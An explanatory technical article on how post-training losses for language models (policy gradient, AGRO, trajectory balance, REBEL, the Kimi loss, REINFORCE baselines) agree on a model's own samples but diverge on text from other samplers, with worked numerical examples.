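# Training objectives that agree on a model's own samples and diverge on samples from elsewhere

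## Why it matters who wrote the training samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first fit those probabilities to a very large body of writing (pre-training), then adjust them so that the model follows instructions, solves problems or declines harmful requests (post-training). In post-training, a program computes a loss from prompts and responses, a number that training should lower. It then uses the gradient of the loss to shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

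Several common losses have different formulas but the same gradient on average when the model being trained has just written the responses itself. When the responses come from an older copy of the model, a person or another model, these losses move the parameters in different directions and often produce different final models. A team can therefore change what a loss does by changing the source of the text, without editing the loss.

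The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. The policy, π, is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given x and the tokens before it. The sampler, μ, is whatever wrote the training responses. Training is on-policy if μ = π at the moment of the update and off-policy otherwise.

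### Where the training text comes from

Strictly on-policy training is less common than discussions of it suggest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most systems use separate software to generate text quickly and to compute gradients. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that the two can give different token probabilities even with identical parameters. *PipelineRL* (2025) identifies two more causes of such differences. The copy that generates text may use rounded parameters, and its parameters may be older than those being trained.

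The lag that produces stale samples, which are responses from earlier checkpoints, is often deliberate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two arrangements. The simpler one keeps the generating copy at most one update out of date. On long tasks with many tool calls, this left hardware idle while the slowest responses finished, so for those tasks the team let generation run without a pause. If new parameters arrive while a response is half written, the model uses them for the rest, so one response can contain tokens from several checkpoints. The team discards a response if any of its tokens comes from a policy more than five versions old.

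Other stages of training use text that the policy never wrote. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the responses it is given. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta used a mixture of human and synthetic text at this stage, and also collected high-reward responses from its much larger model, Muse Spark. Later, the smaller model wrote its own responses and Muse Spark supplied a target for each token. This is a form of distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher.

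Preference learning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the training of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, it comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so neither response came from an Olmo model. For two of its small models, the K2-Horizon team instead drew pairs from the models' own outputs, to stop them from falling into repetitive loops.

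Training samples taken from elsewhere can carry their author's habits. The K2-Horizon team found that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two of the models that generated its data, often mention a "desired oververbosity" level in responses to prompts that don't specify one. In one snapshot of the synthetic data, 9.2% of examples did this, and the team now filters out such examples.

### The objective and its best policy

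A reward r(x, y) is a number that says how good response y is. Training on reward alone would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that exploit faults in the scoring. Many methods therefore also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the starting point of this stage. The charge is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

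$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Here 𝔼 with y ∼ π means an average over responses that the policy generates. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: reverse KL, the version above, averages the log-ratio over the trained model's own distribution, while forward KL averages it over the target's. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) therefore note in *The Importance of Online Data* that estimating reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy, while samples from the reference model are enough for forward KL.

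The regularised objective is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL, where β sets the price of departure:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is the regularised reward of a single response. Not every system includes the penalty; the K2-Horizon team left it out when training its specialist models.

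With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from a candidate:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and putting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

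Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π = π\* and lowers the objective for every other policy, so π\* is the unique optimum. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible text, so training has to approach π\* through samples. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that at the optimum, π\*, every response to a prompt has the same regularised reward, β log Z(x). This holds whoever wrote the response, and squared-error losses can use it.

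### The score, and why it averages to zero

Changing the parameters changes which responses the policy writes. To get the gradient of an expected reward from samples, one uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

$$\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The vector ∇log π(y|x), called the score of response y, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The policy gradient is calculated by multiplying the score of each sampled response by that response's reward, then averaging the results.

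Now suppose every reward equals 1. No policy can then do better than any other, so the gradient has to be zero. The proof takes one line, which *KL for a KL* (2026) gives for the choice of a single token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi\right]=\sum_y\pi\,\frac{\nabla\pi}{\pi}=\nabla\sum_y\pi=\nabla 1=0$$

When the policy π generates the samples, its probabilities weight the sum and also appear in the denominator of the score, so they cancel. This leaves Σ ∇π, the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. If a different distribution μ generates the samples, the sum becomes Σ (μ/π)∇π, which doesn't reduce to that gradient because the probabilities no longer cancel.

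The failure is easiest to see for a single token. Suppose the model has one adjustable number (a logit) per possible token and turns these numbers into probabilities p with a softmax. The score of token *a* is e_a − p, where e_a has a 1 in position *a* and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over the policy's own choices gives p − p = 0, and *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) gives the proof in this form. Averaging over a sampler with probabilities q gives q − p, which points from the policy towards the sampler, the same direction that supervised fine-tuning on the sampler's text moves the model. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its average score can also be zero when it copies the sampler imperfectly, if no small change to the parameters would fit the sampler's text better.

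Most of the agreements between losses rest on the fact that the average score is zero on-policy. In the regularised objective, for example, the policy appears in the reward as well as in the sampling. Differentiating the reward gives −β times the average score, which is therefore zero on-policy, so the gradient is just the average of regularised reward times score.

The identity also justifies subtracting a baseline b from the reward before multiplying by the score. A common choice for b is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. On-policy, the subtraction changes the expected gradient by b times zero, so its only purpose is to reduce noise. Tang, Cohen and their co-authors warn that off-policy it changes the expected update unless the trainer corrects for the sampler.

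### Same value, same gradient, same minimiser

Two losses can agree in value, gradient or minimiser (the policy at which the loss is lowest), and people easily assume that one kind of agreement implies another. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show how wrong this assumption can be, using formulas that programmers differentiate to try to lower the reverse KL.

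Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) equals the reverse KL, but its gradient is the score, which averages to zero. A program that differentiates this estimate therefore adds noise to the update and no pull towards the reference model. In a small experiment by Tang and Munos, the divergence grew. Half the square of the log-ratio does not average to the reverse KL, yet on the policy's own samples its gradient averages to exactly the reverse KL's gradient. An estimate's value and gradient can disagree in this way because differentiating a sampled loss accounts only for the change in each response's loss and leaves out the change in which responses the policy writes.

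A third formula adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio. Its value is again correct, but its expected on-policy gradient is that of the forward KL. Forward and reverse KL have the same minimiser, π = π_ref, so minimising this loss alone gives the intended policy. With a reward added, training settles on a different policy from π\*, because two losses with the same minimiser can have different minimisers once the same term is added to both.

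Some training updates are not the gradient of any loss, so there may be no minimiser to compare. It is then more useful to look for a resting point, a policy at which the expected update is zero. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) call an update consistent if the optimal policy is a resting point. Consistency is a weaker requirement than matching the on-policy gradient everywhere, and a consistent update can take a very different route to the optimum.

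### Importance weights and coverage

There is a textbook repair for samples from the wrong author. Multiply each sample by its importance weight, w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), and the sampler's probabilities drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[w\,f(y)\right]=\sum_y\mu\,\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f(y)\right]$$

This works for any quantity f as long as the sampler can produce every response that the policy can. When f is the score, the average is again zero, and Han and Hu use this to show that a baseline still doesn't change the expected gradient.

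The cost is variance. The weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, and small discrepancies compound. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the variance for a response of H tokens under the simplifying assumption that the ratios at different positions are independent:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\left(1+\chi_t^2\right)-1$$

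χ²_t is the mean squared distance of the token ratio from 1 at position t. If the ratios differ from 1 by about 3%, so that χ²_t is 0.001 at every position, the variance is 1.7 at 1,000 tokens and about 21,900 at 10,000 tokens.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted samples would give the same precision. For a large batch, it is roughly the number of responses divided by 1 + Var(w). A batch of 2,048 responses, the size the K2-Horizon team used for three of its specialists, would be worth about 750 fresh ones at 1,000 tokens each. At 10,000 tokens, a handful of responses would determine the whole update, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) identifies as the core difficulty. *VESPO* (2026) and Cao et al. both consider it impractical to use full-response weights without correction for this reason.

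Practitioners compromise, as in K2-Horizon's trainer, which weights each token by its own ratio and caps that ratio at 2. This keeps the variance low, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a single token's ratio leaves out how likely the policy was to write the preceding text, so the expected gradient is biased. The cap adds another error, and Han and Hu show that with a cap, adding a constant to all rewards can change the update.

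Weighting the samples cannot make up for responses that the sampler never writes. Coverage is the extent to which the sampler's responses include those the trained policy would give. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Their strong condition limits this ratio for every policy that training might consider, while their weaker condition limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. On-policy, the ratio is 1, but a policy can still hardly learn from good responses that it almost never writes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) therefore tracks how often the policy produces optimal responses. This frequency starts at the base model's level and may fall as training changes the policy.

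### An example with two responses

A numerical example with one prompt and two possible responses shows most of these effects. Response A earns reward 1 and response B earns 0. The reference model gives each response probability 1/2, and β = 1. The policy has a single parameter z, the log-odds of A, so it picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sampler picks A with probability m.

The score of A is 1 − p and the score of B is −p. Their average under the sampler is m(1 − p) − (1 − m)p = m − p, which is zero exactly when m = p.

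For the on-policy gradient, the regularised reward of A is 1 − log 2p and that of B is −log 2(1 − p). Weight each by its probability and its score:

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)\left[1-\log 2p\right]+(1-p)(-p)\left[-\log 2(1-p)\right]=p(1-p)(1-z)$$

The last step uses log(p/(1 − p)) = z. A policy that starts at the reference model (z = 0) has a gradient of 0.25 and moves towards A. At z = 2 the gradient is −0.105 and the policy moves back. It settles at z = 1, where p = 0.731. The closed-form optimum is the same, since multiplying the reference probabilities, both 1/2, by e and 1 respectively and rescaling gives e/(e + 1) = 0.731.

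When the policy answers A with probability 0.731, both responses have a regularised reward of 0.620, which is also the value of the objective. The reference model scores 0.5. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward but loses log 2 to the penalty, so it scores 0.307. The objective does not depend on the sampler's m, so the target remains 0.731 whoever writes the responses.

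## Policy gradient and squared-error losses

The policy gradient makes responses with a high regularised reward more likely. The best policy, π\*, is the only policy under which every response to a prompt has the same regularised reward. Another way to find π\* is therefore to minimise a squared-error loss that measures how far the current policy is from meeting this condition. On the policy's own samples, lowering this loss moves the parameters in the same direction as the policy gradient. On other samples, the loss still has its minimum at π\* under fairly mild conditions, while the policy gradient can converge to a different policy or fail to converge.

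### From a condition on the optimum to a loss

The regularised reward of a response is R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If π = π\*, then R(x, y) equals β log Z(x) for every y. Conversely, if R(x, y) equals the same number c for every response y to x, then π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) − c)/β). These probabilities add up to one only if c = β log Z(x), which makes the policy π\*.

A quantity is constant exactly when its variance is zero, so Tang and colleagues propose minimising half the variance of the regularised reward under the sampler, averaged over prompts:

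$$L_\mu(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Tang and colleagues published the method, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), at the AISTATS conference in 2026. The sampler μ only sets the weight of each response's deviation in the loss. If μ can produce every response, the loss is zero at π\* and positive for every other policy.

To get the gradient, hold μ fixed and write R̄ for the mean of R under μ. Differentiating the square gives

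$$\nabla L_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[(R-\bar R)(\nabla R-\nabla\bar R)\right]$$

The term ∇R̄ is the same for every response, and the deviations R − R̄ average to zero, so their product drops out. In ∇R only the log-probability of the response depends on the parameters, so ∇R = −β∇log π. That leaves

$$\nabla L_\mu=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[(R-\bar R)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

When the samples come from the policy itself, the average score is zero, so the term containing R̄ vanishes. The remaining gradient is −β times the average product of regularised reward and score, which equals −β∇J. A gradient descent step on the squared loss is therefore β times a gradient ascent step on the regularised objective J.

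Off-policy, the average score is generally not zero and R̄ matters. At π\*, every R equals R̄, so the update vanishes for any sampler. Without R̄, an update of β² log Z(x) times the average score would remain and push the policy away from its optimum. (The next section deals with which other baselines keep the optimum in place.)

The substitution μ = π has to come after the differentiation, so code must treat the sampled text as fixed data. Differentiating through the sampling as well adds the term ½𝔼[(R − R̄)²∇log π], because the policy can also reduce the variance of its regularised rewards by producing fewer responses whose rewards are far from the mean. Tang and colleagues also test this version, which they call "on-policy AGRO". Its gradient differs from the policy gradient even on fresh samples.

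### The two-response example with a foreign sampler

In the two-response example, the regularised reward of A exceeds that of B by 1 − z. If the sampler picks A with probability m, the squared loss is ½m(1 − m)(1 − z)², and a gradient step moves z in proportion to

$$m(1-m)(1-z)$$

This is zero only at z = 1, where p = 0.731, for every m strictly between 0 and 1. But the sampler affects how quickly z approaches 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from z to 1 halves about every 27 updates if m = 0.5 and about every 700 updates if m = 0.01.

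Compare a policy gradient that takes its reward term from the foreign samples, with the mean reward as baseline, and computes the KL penalty exactly from the policy. The reward term contributes m(1 − m) and the penalty contributes −p(1 − p)z, so z moves in proportion to

$$m(1-m)-p(1-p)z$$

On-policy, m = p and this equals the p(1 − p)(1 − z) of the regularised objective. Off-policy, the reward term has the sampler's weight, m(1 − m), and the penalty term has the policy's, p(1 − p), so the two no longer cancel at z = 1. The squared loss avoids this mismatch because it evaluates the penalty on the same samples as the reward, which gives both terms the weight m(1 − m).

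The mismatch can keep the policy from settling at the optimum, p = 0.731. For z above 0, the pull towards the reference model peaks at 0.224, near p = 0.82, and then weakens as p rises. If m = 0.5, the push is a constant 0.25, which is always stronger than the pull, so the policy passes the optimum and continues to p = 1. This sampler matches the reference model, so the failure occurs in the ordinary case of training on responses that the starting model generated. Any m between 0.34 and 0.66 has the same result. If m = 0.1, the push is only 0.09, and a policy that starts at the reference model stops near p = 0.59. The policy stops at the optimum only if m is 0.731 or, by coincidence, 0.269.

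The version that differentiates through the sampling has the loss ½p(1 − p)(1 − z)², which also approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because a policy that always gives one response has no variance. Training from the reference model still brings p to 0.731, but starting below p = 0.14 or above p = 0.96 drives p to the nearer extreme. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, training from any p below about 0.499 converges to a policy that always gives B, the response that has zero reward.

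### The same identity in statistics and in GFlowNets

Statisticians use the identity in variational inference, which fits an easily sampled distribution q to a target p whose normaliser is too hard to compute. The usual method minimises the reverse KL from q to p. *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the log-variance loss, which is half the variance of log(q/p) under an arbitrary sampler. Since R = β log Z − β log(π/π\*), AGRO's loss is β² times the log-variance loss with π\* as the target.

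Richter and colleagues prove that the log-variance loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL if one sets the sampler to q after differentiating, and they note that the gradients differ if one sets it before. Differentiating a batch estimate of the variance gives an estimator that other researchers had already derived from the policy gradient, with the average of the other samples as the baseline. Richter and colleagues also show that when q is very far from the target or very close to it, this baseline is close to the one that minimises noise.

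Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build an object such as a molecule one step at a time. Training should make the probability of each finished object proportional to a given positive weight. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train them with a squared loss. Its general form has a term for the many orders in which one can assemble the same molecule. A text has only one order, from first token to last, so for a response y with weight u(y) the loss is simply

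$$\left(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi(y)-\log u(y)\right)^2$$

Here Z_θ is a number that training adjusts along with the policy. If the weight is π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), which is π\* before normalisation, the loss becomes (R − β log Z_θ)²/β². This is proportional to the squared distance between the regularised reward R and a learned constant. A language model needs a separate constant for each prompt, and Tang and colleagues recommend learning it with an auxiliary function when each prompt has only one response.

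With several responses per prompt, the average of their regularised rewards can replace the learned constant. For a given policy and sampler, the mean regularised reward is the constant that minimises the squared error, and substituting it turns trajectory balance into the variance loss. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, point out this link to the log-variance loss. They also show that on fresh samples, learning log Z_θ by gradient descent amounts to using a running average as the policy gradient's baseline. A poor estimate of the constant then only adds noise, but off-policy it also changes the expected update, because the error in the constant multiplies an average score that isn't zero.

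### Pairs of responses and the Kimi loss

Losses on pairs avoid the constant altogether. Subtracting one response's regularised reward from another's cancels everything that depends only on the prompt, including log Z(x). With two responses, AGRO's gradient is proportional to the difference R₁ − R₂ times the difference of the scores. Tang and colleagues note its resemblance to contrastive policy gradient, which Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, developed to optimise arbitrary rewards, such as the results of unit tests on code, as simply as preference losses optimise preferences. It uses off-policy samples without importance weights. Flet-Berliac and colleagues tried it on a toy problem and on summarisation, and emphasise that it depends on having the right baseline. (IPO, a preference loss that a later section covers, is a special case.)

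Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, also use the difference within a pair, but they replace the reference model in each round. The policy at the start of round t, π_t, writes one response to each prompt, and the other comes either from π_t or from a fixed dataset. A squared loss then fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards:

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right]-\left[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right]\right)^2$$

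The constant η corresponds to 1/β. If the fit is exact for every pair, the new policy is proportional to π_t·exp(ηr), which is the regularised optimum with π_t as the reference. Because the reference changes each round, the rounds have no common optimum short of the maximum reward. In the two-response example with η = 1, each exact round adds 1 to z, so p rises from 0.5 to 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953 in the first three rounds and continues towards 1.

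Gao and colleagues report that REBEL beat PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm, and DPO, a preference loss, at summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also show that one step of Gauss–Newton, a classical least-squares method, on REBEL's loss reproduces the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities.

The Kimi models come from a loss that looks almost the same but has a different minimum. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, lists improved policy optimisation among the key ingredients of its training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, analyse the loss, which also served for Kimi K2:

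$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r(x)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

τ takes the place of β, and r̄ is the average reward of the responses in the group. The loss thus compares each regularised reward with the mean plain reward, where AGRO uses the mean regularised reward. At the start of a round the two means coincide, since every log-ratio is zero, and the first update is the ordinary policy gradient divided by τ. From the second update on, the samples are stale.

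In the two-response example, with τ = 1 and samples from the reference model, the constant is the mean reward, 0.5, and log Z is 0.620. At p = 0.731, both regularised rewards equal log Z, so they exceed the constant by 0.120. The average score there is 0.5 − 0.731 = −0.231, so a gradient step changes z in proportion to 0.120 × (−0.231) = −0.028. The loss has its minimum at p = 0.714.

Xu and colleagues prove that this gap persists with unlimited samples. The exact minimiser of the Kimi loss maximises reward minus both the KL penalty and a second penalty proportional to the mean squared distance of π/π_t from 1. The difference is large if τ is small and correct answers are rare. For example, if a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and τ = 0.1, the optimum with the KL penalty alone solves it 99.96% of the time, while the minimiser of the Kimi loss solves it about 75% of the time.

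Using the mean reward instead of estimating log Z can be useful. Estimating log Z from a group means averaging exp(r/τ), which here is 22,026 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. In 43% of groups of eight, no answer is correct, and the estimate of log Z is 0 when the true value is 7.7. The mean reward is far less sensitive to whether a group happens to include a correct answer. Xu and colleagues found that training with the mean reward on mathematical problems was more stable than GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, and gave better results. The table compares how the losses handle the normaliser.

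| Loss | Constant that replaces β log Z | Minimum at the regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | A learned number | Yes |
| Log-variance loss, AGRO | Group average of regularised rewards | Yes |
| REBEL | None; it cancels within a pair | Yes, relative to the previous policy |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2 | Group average of plain rewards | No |

### What AGRO did in experiments

Tang and colleagues first tested the off-policy prediction on a small problem in which the policy has a separate entry for every response. All the samples came from the reference model. The KL divergence from the policy to π\* fell to zero with AGRO, but generally did not with a policy gradient that used the same samples and an exact KL penalty, as in the two-response example.

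They then trained Llama 3 8B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the training problems. It wrote four responses per prompt, and a program gave each a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. As the equality of gradients predicts, AGRO and the regularised policy gradient performed alike on fresh samples with β = 0.001, within the noise of two runs each. Both improved test performance by 4% over the reference model.

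The version that also differentiates through the sampling gained 7%. This isn't evidence for off-policy training, since the gain comes from an extra term on fresh samples, and two runs are weak evidence. The gain is also somewhat surprising, because the two-response example suggests that, at this β, the extra term should push the policy towards failure on any problem it solves less than half the time. In a real model, problems share parameters, so gains on the easier ones may have outweighed this effect.

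In the offline test, the reference model again wrote all the responses before training began. Without a penalty, the policy gradient's performance collapsed after repeated passes over this data, but not when it trained on fresh samples. With β = 0.01, AGRO reached a higher peak than the regularised policy gradient and performed better after the same number of passes. The regularised policy gradient's penalty summed the KL divergence over next-token choices along the stored responses, so it differed from the exact penalty in the small problem.

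Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two losses when the trainer replaced fresh samples with stored ones only half the time. At a given KL divergence from the reference model, training with stored samples earned as much reward as fully on-policy training, but it moved away from the reference model more slowly and so improved less in the same number of updates. A squared loss thus seems useful mainly when the samples are far from the policy. Even then, Tang and colleagues warn that AGRO can become unstable, and they suggest combining it with importance weights.

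### When a foreign sampler helps

The GFlowNet experiments favour off-policy training much more strongly. Whitammer and colleagues compared trajectory balance with minimising the reverse KL directly, both on-policy and off-policy. They corrected the off-policy reverse KL gradient with importance weights, so its expected direction was right and any failure had to come from noise.

One task was to learn a distribution over the possible causal graphs behind a dataset of 100 observations. Five variables allow about 29,000 graphs, few enough to compute the true distribution. The model's distance from it was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. On-policy, trajectory balance and the reverse KL gave similar distances, 0.277 and 0.306. Off-policy training reduced the distance to 0.0005 for trajectory balance but raised it to 0.656 for the weighted reverse KL. With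 only three variables, all four methods came within about 0.02 of the true distribution.

The four methods ranked the same in molecule design. The target distribution favoured molecules likely to bind to a certain protein, and the off-policy sampler mixed the policy's choices with uniformly random ones. Whitammer and colleagues trained each method at four learning rates and four settings of the target's sharpness. Off-policy trajectory balance fitted the target best. The on-policy methods were close to each other, although the reverse KL was more sensitive to the learning rate. The weighted off-policy reverse KL did worse than its on-policy version.

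A third task used a 128 × 128 grid with high weights near the four corners. The policy starts in one corner and moves one square at a time, so it can easily miss the other corners. A sampler that was less likely to stop took longer walks and reached the distant corners sooner. This sampler helped both kinds of loss, but it helped trajectory balance more.

In all three tasks, the foreign sampler often tried objects that the policy would have missed. A fixed set of responses from the reference model, as in AGRO's offline test, does not provide this exploration once the policy has moved away from the reference model. Random choices would not work well for language models either, because a response with random tokens is usually nonsense. The experiments show that a squared loss can use a broad sampler without the noise of importance weights, but they do not show how to find a sampler for text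 that is both broad and sensible.

### Limits of the shared minimum

The proof that AGRO's loss has its only minimum at π\* assumes that the sampler can generate every response that the reference model can. If the example had a third response, C, but the sampler could generate only A and B, the loss would be zero whenever A was e times as likely as B, whatever probability the policy gave to C. Unrestricted sampling from a language model meets the assumption in theory, because the softmax gives every token some probability. Tang and colleagues sampled this way. Common settings that exclude unlikely tokens violate the assumption, as does any fixed set of human answers. Even an unrestricted sampler will never generate most possible responses in a run of realistic length.

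The policy also has to be able to represent π\*. Suppose two prompts share the single parameter z. On the first, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0; on the second, both have reward 0. The ideal values of z are 1 and 0, but z can take only one value. The regularised objective has its optimum at z = 0.5. The squared loss has the same optimum if the sampler picks A half the time on both prompts. If the sampler picks A half the time on the first prompt and 10% of the time on the second, the squared loss weights their errors by 0.25 and 0.09, and its minimum is at z = 0.74. A large network has far more freedom than this, but it still has to trade off errors between prompts, so the sampler affects which policy it learns.

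Finally, a finite training run may not reach a loss's minimum, even if that minimum is in the right place. The policy gradient has this problem even when it is computed exactly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a one-prompt example in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to give the best response. Following the exact gradient, with or without a KL penalty, can raise the average reward while making the best response exponentially rare. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many updates.

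The same paper's remedy is to replace the reference model with the latest policy at intervals, which allows a strong penalty in each round without tying the final policy to the starting model. REBEL and the Kimi loss already do this. The paper proves that, for simplified models that train only a final layer on fixed features, on-policy versions of both reach near-maximal reward, and that the number of samples and updates they need depends on how often the starting model gives the best response. The guarantee is for reward without the penalty, so the policy they approach is not the π\* of the original reference model.

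## Baselines and badly rewarded samples

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the score of each sampled response by its reward minus a baseline b. Its expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The baseline b adds −b times the average score to the gradient. The average score is zero on the policy's own samples, but on text from a different sampler it points towards that sampler. Off-policy, a low baseline therefore pulls the policy towards the sampler and a high one pushes it away, so the choice of b can determine which policy training ends at.

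### Where each baseline leads

Change the two-response example so that A earns 1, B earns 0.5 and there is no KL penalty. The best policy always gives A. On fresh samples, z changes in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(1-b)-(1-p)p(0.5-b)=0.5\,p(1-p)$$

The baseline cancels, and p goes to 1 whatever its value. If the sampler instead picks A with probability m = 0.1, z changes in proportion to

$$0.1(1-b)(1-p)-0.9(0.5-b)p$$

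With b = 0, this is zero at p = 0.1/0.55 = 0.18. Both responses have positive weights, so each sample makes its own response more likely. Because B makes up 90% of the data, the trained policy gives B, the worse response, 82% of the time. With b = 0.5, B has zero weight, and p goes to 1.

| Baseline | Weight on A | Weight on B | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 11 | 10.5 | 0.104 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.182 |
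| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 |

At b = −10 the two weights are nearly equal, and the policy almost copies the sampler.

The resting point at b = 0 is the sampler's distribution with each probability multiplied by the reward and rescaled. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, show that training with non-negative rewards and no baseline always moves the policy toward this distribution while the sampler stays fixed. If the trained policy replaces the sampler after each round, the odds of A double every round, and p is 0.99 after ten rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a policy with a separate logit for every response and exact expected updates, training reaches the optimum as long as these replacements continue, however many updates separate them.

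They also find that stale samples can speed up learning. Suppose there are K responses and the starting policy gives the best one a small probability x. From some such starting points, on-policy training needs at least on the order of (1/x)^(K−1) updates, because it first settles on a worse response. Refreshing the sampler only about every 1/x updates cuts this to the order of (1/x)·log(1/x). For three responses and x = 0.01, those expressions are 10,000 and about 460, ignoring constant factors.

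### Why negative weights are dangerous

The last row of the table looks harmless, since p still goes to 1, but the training behind it never comes to rest. With b = 0.6 the loss is

$$-0.04\log p+0.09\log(1-p)$$

and it falls without limit as p approaches 1. Every tenfold cut in B's probability lowers the loss by another 0.21. By the time p is 0.999, the next such cut adds only 0.00045 to the expected reward.

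*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) traces the instability of off-policy REINFORCE to this unbounded term. Fresh sampling limits the term's effect, because a policy that has nearly stopped writing a response rarely adds it to the training data. Stored data still contain the response at the original rate. At p = 0.99, the update to z is 0.005 on fresh samples and 0.09 on stored ones, and the update on stored samples does not shrink as p rises further.

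In a real network, such updates keep pushing logits towards minus infinity, which can affect other responses that depend on the same parameters. A negative weight also doesn't specify what should replace the bad response, so the probability that response loses goes to other text, which may be worse.

The usual baseline is the mean reward of a group of responses, so every response with a below-average reward gets a negative weight. The weights in a group sum to zero, so good and bad responses should have about equal influence in opposite directions. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss multiplies each weight by the response's log-probability under the current policy. On stale data, these log-probabilities can differ in scale between good and bad responses, in which case their contributions to the loss no longer balance.

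### Asymmetric REINFORCE

One remedy is to keep the plain update and lower the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reason that a model can learn little from another policy's failures, because it might never have produced them. Their method, AsymRE, therefore sets the baseline slightly below the sampler's mean reward.

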